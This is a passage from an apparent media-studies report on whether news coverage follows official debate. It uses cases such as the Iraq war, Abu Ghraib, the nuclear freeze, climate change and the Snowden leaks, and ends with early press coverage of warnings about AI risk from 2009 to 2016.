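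His distinction between a policy and its execution matters for anyone counting positions. A newspaper may publish many complaints that an invasion is slow, costly and badly planned, all of which assume that the invasion should succeed. Measured by tone, these complaints count as opposition, but they add no position to the range of debate.

Mermin's conclusion depends on whom he counted. Hayes and Guardino note in *Influence from Abroad* that he left foreign critics out of most of his analysis because he thought their arguments rarely address American concerns and often strike Americans as irrational. When Entman counted foreigners in coverage of Grenada and Panama, he found that the Times and the television networks relied heavily on them for opposition while Congress offered little. Both findings can hold, because American critics outside government were scarce and foreign officials filled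 some of the gap.

*The President, the Press, and the War-Making Power* comes closer to the kind of test that AI coverage requires, because it follows a single argument, that a president needs Congress's authorisation before using force. It traces the argument through ABC News, The New York Times and presidential news conferences during a military build-up against Iraq. The media virtually ignored the argument until Congress and the Bush administration began to fight over it. Any law professor could have made the argument, which rests on the text of the Constitution, so a shortage of sources can hardly explain the delay.

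Althaus (2003), in *When News Norms Collide, Follow the Lead*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the 1990 to 1991 Gulf crisis. He analysed the policy arguments on evening television news and found that people outside American government institutions produced far more criticism of American involvement than officials did. Criticism on television also did not tend to rise or fall with criticism from officials, which is a bigger problem for Bennett's hypothesis. Bennett and Jarol Manheim had earlier found that coverage in The New York Times did follow the range of official debate at each stage of the crisis, so the results may differ partly because one study examined television and the other a newspaper.

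Althaus's finding contradicts the proportional standard, but the limits standard may still hold. Congress was divided over the war, so opposition to fighting was already within the range of official debate, and an outsider who repeats a senator's objection does not extend that range, however often he appears. Outsiders would have extended it only by making arguments that no official was making, and counting critical statements by source does not show whether they did.

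### Iraq: opposition from abroad

In October 2002 Congress authorised President George W. Bush to invade Iraq. A majority of Democratic senators voted in favour, though 133 members of the House and 23 senators voted no. The Democrats did not oppose the war loudly or as a united party. Hayes and Guardino found that mainstream news reported very little of their dissent over the following months and paid little attention to anti-war protests.

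*Whose Views Made the News?* (2010) covers all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq on ABC, CBS and NBC from 1 August 2002 to 19 March 2003. The networks quoted administration officials most, anti-war groups and opposition Democrats were barely heard, and the coverage as a whole favoured war. This seems to fit Bennett's theory, or a harsher version of it in which the losing side of a congressional vote almost disappears from the news. But the networks also regularly reported opposition from Iraq and from officials of countries such as France who wanted a diplomatic solution.

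An earlier version of the study covered 908 stories on ABC and CBS, according to Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008). Supportive quotes made up 34 per cent of the total, neutral ones 35 and opposed ones 30, but most of the opposed quotes came from foreign or United Nations sources. According to the breakdown in CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI*, Saddam Hussein and his subordinates supplied 40 per cent of the anti-war quotes, other foreign sources 17 and United Nations officials 8. That leaves 35 per cent from other sources, so the same article's remark that the networks almost completely shut off domestic critics looks a little too strong.

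American viewers could hardly treat Saddam Hussein as a credible judge of whether to invade Iraq. If his side is excluded, allied, other foreign and UN voices account for about a quarter of the anti-war quotes, or between 7 and 8 per cent of all quotes. These are the quotes that test the limits standard. The French position, roughly that UN inspectors should have more time and the UN should decide, also had American advocates. Senator Carl Levin had proposed making the use of force depend on UN approval, but the Senate voted the proposal down. The foreign officials therefore kept in the news a view that American officials had already put forward unsuccessfully.

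Hayes and Guardino attribute the pattern to two habits of reporters. Journalists want balance and conflict in a story, and they look elsewhere when Washington stops providing them. They also look for people with the institutional authority to affect the outcome, which members of the UN Security Council had in 2003. A peace march offers conflict but lacks that authority. The National Interest's *Foreign Influence in the News?*, a review of the book, adds that vocal opposition from Democrats in Congress would probably have made the foreigners much less important.

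Like the Libya case, this amends the hypothesis so that "officials" includes foreign officials when they can affect events. The change is substantial for AI, because a disagreement between the US and the EU over regulation might widen the range of views in American coverage even while American officials agree with one another.

### What to call Abu Ghraib

In April 2004 CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers humiliating and hurting prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq. No official had planned the disclosure, and the pictures were worse than anything critics of the war had been saying. *When the Press Fails* (Bennett, Lawrence and Livingston, 2007) found that news reports overwhelmingly called the events "abuse" and seldom "torture".

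"Abuse" suggests soldiers who broke the rules, which was the administration's account, whereas "torture" raises the question of whether somebody wrote rules that allowed it. Bennett and colleagues set out evidence that connected the prison to American interrogation policy, so reporters had enough material for the harsher reading. But they lacked senior officials willing to challenge the administration in public. Newspapers did print challenges, but often as small fragments on the back pages, and reporters frequently knew more than their stories conveyed.

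The episode therefore supports indexing in a case where the theory seemed most likely to fail. A leak put a shocking subject into the news without official permission, yet the coverage that followed stayed close to the official interpretation. This conclusion may rest too heavily on one word, since a cautious editor might avoid "torture" for legal reasons even if senators were using it. Checking whether news outlets changed their vocabulary when prominent officials changed theirs would settle the matter.

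Bennett and colleagues contrast the Iraq years with two cases of bolder reporting. In Watergate, the Washington Post's confidential source was second in command at the FBI, and government investigations and court cases gave the newspaper's stories official backing. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, key officials were on holiday and the administration had no account ready, so journalists reported what they saw, though coverage soon returned to its routine. Katrina resembles the exception that Bennett had allowed in 1990 for governments in disarray.

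They conclude that current or former officials who speak out without an investigation, a court case or a congressional hearing behind them often get a hostile reception and brief news coverage. Edward Snowden's later leak about American surveillance is one test of this conclusion, and AI employees who resign in protest are another.

### Frames that flow downhill

Indexing describes how the news resembles official debate, but it explains little about how an interpretation gets from a president's speech into a headline. Entman (2003) models that route in *Cascading Activation*. He calls an interpretation a frame, meaning a selection of facts together with a judgement of what they amount to. "Terrorists committed a crime" and "terrorists started a war" can describe the same attack, but the first suggests a police investigation and the second a military response.

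In Entman's cascade model, frames pass from the administration to other elites, such as members of Congress, former officials and foreign policy experts, then to news organisations, the words and pictures they produce, and finally the public. Bartholomew Sparrow (2004), reviewing Entman's book *Projections of Power*, notes that a frame can also pass directly from the administration to the media without other elites accepting it first.

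Suppose the president calls an attack an act of war. Senators repeat the phrase, newspapers put maps of the enemy's country on their front pages, and readers come to see a military response as the natural one. If readers are uneasy, polls and letters may carry their doubts back to the press and Congress, and a few senators may begin to ask about diplomacy. Entman allows for this feedback but does not treat it as the rule, because ordinary people mostly lack the means to send their views back up the cascade.

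The model improves on indexing because it gives other elites and journalists some ability to resist a frame or supply another. Its flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any sequence of events is compatible with a model in which influence can move in every direction. The claim that more influence moves down than up is still testable, but testing it requires dated evidence from each level, which few studies of war coverage have collected.

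Handley's *Cascading activation* combined indexing with the cascade model to study the struggle after 11 September 2001 over whether Israel was an asset or a liability in Bush's "war on terrorism". He argues that when a president is trying to build an international coalition, the news media may also index their coverage to the coalition's members, and allied governments can then add frames to the cascade. But in his account the president still spreads frames through American news more effectively than anyone else.

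Evidence for a downward flow is thin outside the United States. *The 2003 Iraqi war in the media* (Walgrave and Verhulst, 2005) reports Marc Hooghe and Dietlind Stolle's comparison of television news in nine countries before the war. British coverage differed little from coverage in Germany and Belgium, although Britain's government supported the war and theirs opposed it. Only American and, to some extent, French stations stood out. The comparison covered one week and few stories per country, so it casts some doubt on a downward flow but does not refute it.

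Entman developed his cascade model for foreign policy, where the White House has classified information and command of the military. For AI, it is disputed who occupies the top level. A company that names a risk, publishes its own tests and briefs legislators before any of them has formed a view would hold the position Entman gives the administration.

### Events that nobody planned

By the late 1990s a correspondent with a portable satellite link could broadcast from a war or an earthquake without waiting for a briefing. In *Gatekeeping, Indexing, and Live-Event News*, Livingston and Bennett (2003) asked whether this freed reporters from relying on officials. They defined event-driven news as coverage of activities, such as a battle or an accident, that are spontaneous at first and that officials do not manage from within institutions. The definition excludes press conferences about those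 events.

Researchers drew a random sample of 1,200 from nearly 51,000 stories that CNN's international desk broadcast in the United States between 1994 and 2001, and discarded those archived by mistake. Coders decided what had prompted each story and whether any official appeared in it. They agreed on 85 per cent of a test set, a figure not corrected for chance. The hard cases were mostly stories that began with an event and moved on to politics, such as coverage of congressional hearings about the attacks of 11 September.

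Event-driven stories became more common over the period, especially in live broadcasts after 1998, and stories that began inside institutions became rarer. Officials still appeared in 300 of the 344 event-driven stories in the main table (87 per cent). The share was the same in live broadcasts (171 of 196), where a reporter in the field has the most freedom.

The result contradicts the idea that officials decide what the news is about, but not Bennett's hypothesis, which concerns whose views are reported once a subject is in the news. It amends the hypothesis by adding a second way for a subject to get into the news. The result may show little about the range of views, because Livingston and Bennett counted officials of any country, named or anonymous, and even phrases like "the White House said". A story in which a local mayor weeps over a bombed school and one in which the Pentagon explains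 why it hit the school would both count as having an official source.

Regina Lawrence, who later wrote *When the Press Fails* with Livingston and Bennett, had argued in a study of police brutality that dramatic events make problems harder for officials to define and give challengers an opening. Livingston and Bennett doubt that case studies like hers are typical, but they can't refute her with their data, since a story that quotes an official may also quote a challenger. They also describe a case that shows why reporters still turn to officials. In 1998 CNN broadcast an investigation alleging that American forces had used nerve gas on their own deserters during the Vietnam War. Senior journalists at the network had checked the story with official sources, heard doubts and tried to stop it. After the Pentagon denounced the report, CNN retracted it and dismissed key people who had worked on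 it.

After an unplanned event, journalists may quote witnesses and independent experts for hours or weeks before officials settle on an explanation, and a position that no official holds could become respectable in that time. A random sample captures each event on only one day, so a researcher would have to follow the same event from its first report onwards to see whether challengers were the main voices in the first days of coverage.

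## Nuclear, climate and surveillance coverage, 1980 to 2015

Coverage of nuclear weapons, climate change and surveillance is a closer precedent for AI than war coverage is. Governments hold most of the knowledge about a war, but companies and researchers hold much of the knowledge about AI. Climate scientists similarly understood global warming before legislators did, and in 2013 a contractor for an American intelligence agency knew things about surveillance that most members of Congress did not. Nuclear weapons are an intermediate case, because governments kept their plans secret but physicists could explain what a warhead does to a city.

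### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s a mass movement in the United States called for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. President Reagan, who was expanding the American arsenal, opposed it. In *Freezing out the public*, Entman and Rojecki (1993) described government policy as going against a stable and perhaps deeply felt majority opinion. They concluded that the news media helped to keep the public quiet, and even supportive. Under Bennett's proposed guideline, reporters should have looked beyond officials when covering the freeze, as they should have when covering aid to the contras.

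Entman and Rojecki examined reporters' judgements of the nuclear freeze movement, such as whether its supporters were rational, had any expertise or had any power. These judgements affect the range of coverage because positions that reporters ridicule don't count as part of it. If a story describes the costumes at a rally and then takes its account of the Soviet arsenal from the Pentagon, readers learn that some people want a freeze but not why a strategist might want one.

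Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield proposed a nuclear freeze resolution in March 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a version of it in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. Some officials were therefore arguing for a freeze for more than a year, and a press that followed the full range of official opinion would have taken their arguments seriously. But the resolution could not bind the president, and the Senate never passed it. If coverage still treated the freeze as naive, reporters were following the officials who controlled the arsenal, which Zaller and Chiu call power indexing.

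Officials also controlled the evidence. When critics pointed to published figures, a president could always answer that the secret ones were worse. Rojecki's *Silencing the Opposition* (1999) begins its history with what he calls official fictions, such as Kennedy's "missile gap" and Reagan's "window of vulnerability", both claims that a Soviet lead in missiles left the United States exposed. Antinuclear movements had mixed success in debunking them.

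If AI coverage follows the pattern of the nuclear freeze, polls and marches will produce stories about those events, but reporters will treat a halt to AI development as a serious policy only once people who could order one discuss it. Support from a few legislators may not be enough if the executive opposes them and their bill has no force.

### Climate scientists and politicians

Experts largely agree about climate change, but American politicians do not. If experts set the range of coverage, newspapers would question human-caused warming about as rarely as climate scientists do. If politicians set it, that doubt would appear wherever a major party voiced it.

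For years American reporters gave climate scientists and people who doubted them roughly equal recognition. Many researchers blame the professional habit of balance, which leads reporters to quote both sides of a dispute, and some think the habit has since weakened. But balance alone doesn't explain which disputes get this treatment, since reporters covering a new fossil rarely call a creationist. Someone has to vouch that a dispute has two sides before reporters quote both, and elected politicians are well placed to do that.

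Evidence from other countries is mixed. Grundmann and Scott (2012) used software to analyse the wording of climate stories in four developed countries and found that, despite differences in national politics, people who called for action were far more prominent than sceptics in all four. Because prominence is a matter of proportion, this finding is more relevant to the proportional standard than to the limits standard.

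Olausson (2009) found that three Swedish newspapers were reluctant to show any scientific uncertainty that might undermine the demand for collective action. She attributed this to the papers responding to their political setting, which increasingly included the European Union as well as Sweden. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists set the range of views in the news. Climate scientists readily discuss how much warming to expect and how soon, so a newspaper that avoids uncertainty reports a narrower range of views than scientists hold. Political agreement seems to have narrowed the coverage, as Mermin found it did when nobody in Washington disputed a military intervention.

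Party politics affected what Americans believed about climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt climate change, and that news exposure was perhaps the strongest predictor of that doubt. News exposure had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Scientists agree on both subjects, so scientific consensus can't explain the difference. Tesler also ran an experiment and compared periods and countries in which politicians talked about climate differently, and found each time that political messages strongly affected opinion. The doubts reached these readers through the news, and few can have come from climate scientists.

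Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that party cues, or signs in the news of where a party's leaders stand, provoked a backlash among these voters when they came from Democratic leaders. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986 to 2014, and compared it with measures of possible causes, which they built with automated methods. They study public opinion and not the range of coverage, but their explanation works only if news stories featured Democratic politicians prominently enough for Republicans to react against them. A reader who learns about the science mainly through Al Gore may come to see it as a Democratic cause.

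*Time to Wake Up* (2021) took climate speeches by members of Congress between 1996 and 2015 from the *Congressional Record*, counted them by party and used software to group them by topic. It concludes that legislators' attention to climate adapted to news stories and outside events. This reverses the usual direction of indexing, but only for the amount of attention. A flood or a scientific report can prompt both the articles and the speeches, while the parties still determine which positions the speeches contain. Entman's cascade model allows for this reversal, because influence can also travel upwards from the press to politicians.

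On this evidence, scientists supplied the main position, while politicians had more influence over which other positions appeared beside it. American politicians kept a doubt in the news that most scientists had given up, while in Sweden political agreement coincided with coverage that left out uncertainty scientists still had. AI researchers disagree about extinction far more than climate scientists disagree about warming, so journalists covering AI can find dissenting experts without help from politicians. If AI coverage follows the climate pattern, newspapers will report a party's position on AI whatever researchers think, and if the parties agree, newspapers may drop doubts that many researchers still hold.

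### The wiretapping story, 2004 to 2005

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to monitor some international calls and emails of people inside the United States without a court warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 forbids this. As the media watchdog FAIR puts it, the programme was legal only if a president has essentially unlimited powers in wartime.

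In the spring of 2004 Thomas Tamm, who worked at the Justice Department, contacted Eric Lichtblau of The New York Times, according to HuffPost. Lichtblau and his colleague James Risen worked on the surveillance story for several months. Shortly before the presidential election that November, senior administration officials persuaded the paper's editors not to print it, although both reporters wanted to publish. The officials argued that the article would compromise their ability to track terrorists, NPR (2005) reported. The dispute caused friction in the paper's Washington bureau, according to The Seattle Times' *Timing, book raise questions* (2005). Two New York Times journalists quoted in Newswatch's *Critics Question Timing of Surveillance Story* (2005) thought their editors had been too cautious but had acted in good faith.

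The Times finally published the wiretap story on 16 December 2005, although the administration still opposed publication and no official had publicly criticised the programme. Ten days earlier, Bush had called the publisher, the executive editor and the Washington bureau chief to the Oval Office and asked them not to run it (Sherman, 2005, *Why Times Ran Wiretap Story, Defying Bush*).

Risen, however, had written a book, *State of War*, with a chapter that described the programme. He showed Lichtblau the chapter in the autumn of 2005, and the publisher planned to release the book in January. HuffPost points out that the editors could look weak if the book broke a story they had suppressed. Bill Keller, the executive editor, denied any connection between the book and the decision to publish. The Irish Times' *Furore over paper's decision to withhold report on US eavesdropping* quotes his statement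 that the paper published because the story was "fully reported, checked and ready" and the administration's objections no longer convinced the editors. Senator John Cornyn accused the paper of holding the story to help sell the book. Several Times journalists told NPR that Cornyn had it backwards and the paper had published reluctantly.

Keller's explanation may be true even if the book also influenced the decision. The reporters had another year to find sources, and better reporting makes it easier to refuse a president. But the book's publication date probably better explains the timing, since reporting is seldom complete on a particular day. Most likely, the extra work made the story printable and the book made further delay embarrassing.

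The surveillance case counts against the strict version of the claim, because a leading newspaper treated a charge against the president as credible before officials argued about it in public. *Bush Lets U.S. Spy on Callers Without Courts* (Risen and Lichtblau, 2005) drew on about a dozen current and former officials who privately doubted whether the programme was legal. Within a week of its publication, Bush had confirmed and defended the programme, and the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee had promised hearings (RFE/RL, 2005).

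This conclusion is limited because officials were already divided in private, so the reporters were passing on a disagreement inside the government rather than adding a view that nobody there held. The reporters were also cautious. They asked whether the NSA had "stretched, if not crossed" the constitutional limits, but did not say that it had (Shorenstein Center, 2012). The delay in publication also shows how much influence officials had. While the administration presented a united case in private meetings, the newspaper's editors held back a true and important story until after the election.

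### The Snowden leaks and the official response

On 5 June 2013 The Guardian, a British newspaper, published a secret court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give the US government records of millions of Americans' calls. The next day it described PRISM, a programme that collected data from Google, Facebook, Apple and other internet companies. The source was Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, who soon identified himself. He had given documents to journalists in several countries, so officials could no longer stop publication by persuading one editor.

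Russell and Waisbord (2017), in *The Snowden Revelations and the Networked Fourth Estate*, describe a pattern that lasted through 2013. A leading news organisation published a leak, and then came stories about the replies of officials and companies and about hearings in Congress and the courts. These were the main steps:

| Date | Disclosures | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 June 2013 | Verizon order, then PRISM | President Obama defends the programmes |
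| 24 July | | House rejects limits on phone-record collection |
| 31 July | | Senate Judiciary Committee holds a hearing |
| 1 August | US secretly funded GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA | |
| 9 August | | White House publishes its legal case |
| 29–30 October | NSA broke into Google and Yahoo data centres | House Intelligence Committee holds a hearing |
| 16 December | | A federal judge finds the phone programme likely unconstitutional |
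| 18 December | | Obama's review group reports |
| 16–17 January 2014 | NSA collected text messages | Obama announces reforms but does not end bulk collection |
| June 2015 | | USA Freedom Act ends the NSA's bulk collection of phone records |

Justin Amash, a Republican, proposed an amendment to stop the NSA from collecting the phone records of people who were not under investigation, and the House rejected it by 217 votes to 205. The leaders of both parties opposed it, but most Democrats and a large minority of Republicans voted for it. The leaders' opposition fits a front-page Times article from June. According to an editorial in Columbia Journalism Review, the article made a solid case that neither party's leaders had any real interest in disclosing more about the programmes.

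The start of the split is harder to date. Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, had warned since 2011 that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, the main counterterrorism law, and that Americans would be angry if they knew about it. A strict reader could count this as a public disagreement among officials two years before the leak, in which case the Snowden coverage doesn't refute the strict version. But secrecy rules kept the senators from saying what the interpretation was, so newspapers could do little with the warning until the leak revealed enough for everyone to argue about.

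### American coverage

On 6 June, the day after the first leak, the Times criticised the surveillance in an editorial called "President Obama's Dragnet". The Wall Street Journal responded the next day with "Thank You for Data-Mining", and nearly all its opinion pieces on the subject that month defended surveillance. Together, the two papers presented both sides of the argument about legality, security and privacy almost seven weeks before the House voted.

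Russell and Waisbord found that the debate was fairly narrow. Both newspapers relied on public officials and corporate leaders in the United States, and their columnists were more likely to debate whether the surveillance was constitutional than whether it was moral. Few asked what Americans owed the foreigners the NSA was watching. Smaller outlets went further. The left-wing magazine Mother Jones argued that leaks were now the only way to learn what the government was doing, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, explained to readers how to protect themselves. Nationwide protests on 4 July 2013 and in February 2014 produced no surge of coverage in any outlet in the sample, much as the freeze precedent would suggest.

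Columbia Journalism Review's *On the NSA, the media may tilt right* reports a word count by Albert Wong and Valerie Belair-Gagnon, covering articles on the surveillance law and its secret court in four large American newspapers in July 2013. They counted fifteen words that they associated with support, such as "security" and "terrorism", and fifteen that they associated with opposition, such as "privacy" and "liberty". The supportive words were more frequent in all four papers, by 36 per cent in USA Today, 24 in the Los Angeles Times, 14 in The New York Times and 11 in The Washington Post. By this measure the press seems to have favoured the government, but word counts are a poor guide to positions, since a sentence like "This programme does nothing to protect us from terrorism" contains two of the supportive words and none of the opposing ones.

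Klomp and van Gorp (2021) reached a different result by reading the articles. *Setting the Standard?* analyses how five American and five British popular news sites first reported five disclosures from June and July 2013, including those on PRISM and on spying against China, Europe and Latin America. The sites reported the two governments' justifications, but other sources in the same stories often refuted them, and critical opinions tended to be more prominent. Klomp and van Gorp suggest that the governments had no justification ready because they had never expected to defend the programmes in public, and that journalists had no established way of describing the programmes. The situation resembles the disarray that Bennett treated as an exception to indexing, and also the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans.

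Sorokina (2015), in *Indexing the White House Statements Regarding Snowden and NSA*, compared White House statements with opinion pieces in the Times and the Journal. She found varied opinions and concluded that indexing had not occurred. But by late July nearly half the House had voted against the White House, so her result rules out only a crude form of the theory, in which newspapers copy the president.

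### British coverage

The largest count in Britain comes from a team at Cardiff University. In *The Normalization of Surveillance and the Invisibility of Digital Citizenship*, Wahl-Jorgensen, Bennett and Taylor (2017) coded 538 stories from national newspapers and 249 from blogs, drawn from five periods of heavy coverage between the first leaks in June 2013 and the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015. (This is Lucy Bennett, not the W. Lance Bennett who proposed indexing.)

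Politicians and their spokespeople made up 40.8 per cent of the sources in the newspapers, journalists 10.7 per cent and ordinary citizens 5.9 per cent. The most common opinion, that surveillance was acceptable or should increase, appeared 109 times (9 per cent of all opinions coded), while the view that it was unacceptable or should be reduced appeared 91 times (7.5 per cent). In the blogs, 7.9 per cent of opinions were for surveillance and 19.6 per cent against. Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that newspapers made mass surveillance seem normal. Bakir and McStay (2018) similarly told a British inquiry into human rights that journalists preferred the intelligence agencies' version.

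The newspaper figures support a weaker conclusion. If press opinion were evenly divided, a gap as large as 109 to 91 would occur by chance about one time in five. The ten most common opinions also include other criticisms, such as that the agencies should be more accountable or that privacy is a human right, and other arguments on the government's side, such as that the leaks had harmed intelligence work. In total, critical opinions come to 24.8 per cent and supportive ones to 21.1, though the critical total falls to 19.4 if the complaint that spying damages international relations doesn't count as criticism. The newspapers were close to balance on either count, and much of that balance came from The Guardian, which published 153 of the stories. In the other papers, support for surveillance outnumbered opposition by 70 to 52.

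The design also favours the government's side. Two of the five periods followed terrorist killings, when politicians were asking for more surveillance. Ordinary people were the targets in 56.7 per cent of references to targets in the first period but only 22.5 per cent over all five, partly because two later samples covered spying on embassies and foreign leaders. The coders tested their agreement on only 23 stories, all from blogs. They agreed on fewer than 80 per cent of decisions about sources, so the shares of politicians and citizens among sources are rough.

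Criticism continued even though British party leaders mostly agreed. Prime Minister David Cameron insisted the agencies had broken no laws, and in 2014 all three main parties backed an emergency law that kept communications data available to them. If national officials set the limits of coverage, as the theory holds, opposition should have become scarce. Some of the criticism came from officials elsewhere, such as the German member of the European Parliament whom The Independent quoted on spying against allies. Some came from within the governing party, when Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, said the public deserved to know. The Guardian, which had obtained the documents, had its own reasons to keep printing arguments for publishing them.

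Television coverage looks closer to Bennett's prediction. Lischka's *Surveillance discourse in UK broadcasting since the Snowden revelations* found that justifications for surveillance often came from members of the government, who usually cited terrorism. Criticism came from Snowden himself and from politicians, rarely from journalists or campaign groups, and very rarely from citizens.

The Cardiff researchers also provide some of the evidence about journalists' reasoning that W. Lance Bennett's study of the contra debate lacked. For *Surveillance normalization and critique*, Wahl-Jorgensen, Bennett and Cable (2017) interviewed eleven British journalists who had covered the subject and found most of them critical of mass surveillance. Tom Cheshire of Sky News called the coverage "very much on the side of the security services". The researchers cite indexing to explain the gap between what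 reporters thought and what newspapers printed, which they attribute to dependence on official sources. This explanation is reasonable, but the sample is small, and the interviews took place in late 2015, when reporters may have remembered themselves as more sceptical than they had been.

### Before and after the House vote

No count in these studies tracks the range of positions month by month, so the effect of the 24 July vote has to be partly inferred. Criticism clearly began before the vote. The Times condemned the programme in an editorial the day after the first leak, and the five disclosures that Klomp and van Gorp examined all predate the vote. If the vote had opened the press to critics, these articles should have been cautious.

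The monthly story counts also show no sign that the vote increased coverage. The Times printed 119 stories on the subject in June, 56 in July, 34 in August and 27 in September. The count rose to 52 in October, when Congress held hearings and new leaks appeared. Russell and Waisbord identify a burst of coverage that began on 25 July, the day after the vote, but they attribute it to Snowden's search for asylum, further leaks and official replies.

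Later official decisions may have widened the range of arguments. Russell and Waisbord noticed an unusual argument recurring in both newspapers between mid-December and early January, after a judge had ruled against the phone programme and Obama's review group had reported. The argument was that people will always abuse power, so only legislation can prevent abuse. By late January writers were asking whether old ideas about rights suited new technology. The documents had started a debate about one programme, and the judge and the review group seem to have encouraged a broader one about who should control such programmes.

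Snowden's case also tests the conclusion of *When the Press Fails* that critics from inside government who lack institutional backing get a hostile reception and brief coverage. His reception was hostile. A commentary from the Cato Institute recalls scorn and outright attacks, mostly from members of Congress but also from the press. But the coverage lasted, because officials had to explain the documents he brought, whatever they thought of him, and each new batch gave reporters another story. *Media Coverage of Edward Snowden in 2013* (2014), a study of ten online outlets, found that they portrayed him more favourably over time.

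This suggests that an AI company employee who resigns with a warning will affect coverage less than one who hands over internal test results, because a company can dismiss an opinion more easily than a document. A leak should widen coverage fastest when companies and officials have not agreed on a response, and their spokespeople will probably dominate the stories that follow. A leak could also go unpublished for months if only one newspaper has it and the government tells the editors that printing it would help an enemy.

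## AI in the news, 2015 to 2019: dangers named and people quoted

Governments had almost nothing to do with the first prominent news stories about people losing control of AI. In February 2009 the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, brought computer scientists together at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of their work. That summer the New York Times ran a front-page article on the meeting, describing a debate among researchers over whether to limit work that might lead to "loss of human control" over computer systems. The panel's chairs reported in August that participants had been sceptical overall of any large-scale loss of control. The newspaper had therefore given prominence to a worry that only some insiders shared and on which no official had yet taken a side.

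### Warnings and the people who gave them

British newspapers at first treated the idea of existential risk from AI as a curiosity. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database and found about 200 British articles from 2007 to June 2023 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", a term for dangers that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Some tabloids nicknamed it the centre for Terminator studies, after the films about killer robots.

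Better-known people took up the subject in 2014. In May, The Independent published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. Hawking later warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and had invested in the AI laboratory DeepMind, called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Of these five, only Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, was a prominent AI researcher at the time. Musk was clearly an AI insider from December 2015, when he helped found OpenAI.

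A much larger group of specialists joined in on 11 January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute released an open letter on research priorities. The institute, a volunteer-run organisation led by Tegmark, had held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico the week before. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed at the start. They included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel. Hawking and Musk signed too. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000.

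The text that these people signed was mild. The opening of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the possible benefits of AI as huge and asks for research on how to gain them while "avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter does not mention extinction, although an attached list of research topics covers how to keep control of advanced systems. Yet the trade publication CIO, in *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, described it as a letter about AI developing beyond human control. Four days after the letter's release, Musk, the most alarmed of the famous signatories, announced a $10 million donation for the research it called for, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The donation made him the famous signatory most closely tied to the letter in public.

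Readers could easily have confused two claims that had different backers. Many leading AI scientists had endorsed the claim that making AI safe deserved research. The main backers of the claim that AI might end humanity were Hawking, Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014. In 2015 the Times attributed this worry to "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking".

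Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, studied the warnings of 2014 to 2018. He argues that prestigious experts from other fields shaped the view of AI as an existential threat, and that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The second claim is too strong, since AI experts signed the 2015 letter, but it holds up better if limited to talk of extinction. For his later thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, who told him that hype could harm their research because people might expect or fear more than it could deliver.

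Hawking's prominence fits poorly with every version of Bennett's theory. He had no power over AI policy and ran no laboratory, so reporters who followed the people able to affect the outcome would have had little reason to call him. They more likely quoted him because he was famous. If newspapers had treated extinction as credible purely on his word, that would count against both the strict and the broad version of the claim about AI coverage. The broad version still holds because insiders had already disagreed in public. The Asilomar researchers were debating loss of control in 2009, and Russell shared the byline with Hawking in 2014.

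Prominent people in technology continued to disagree about the dangers of AI. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called doomsday talk irresponsible, and Elon Musk replied that Zuckerberg had a limited understanding of the subject. But journalists can always find some dispute among researchers, so the broad version of the claim that coverage follows elite debate passes this test too easily for the result to mean much.

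### What officials said

For most of this period, one report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the American government's position on AI. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held four workshops on AI, including one in June on safety and control, and asked the public for information. It published its conclusions in the report on 12 October, according to Inside Privacy's *White House releases report on the future of artificial intelligence*.

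The officials defined general AI as a "notional future AI system" at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. They thought it was at least decades away and that long-term worries about superintelligent systems should have little effect on current policy. They still recommended watching progress and investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, had sent the White House a submission, so it was pleased that officials had acknowledged the discussion at all. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising".

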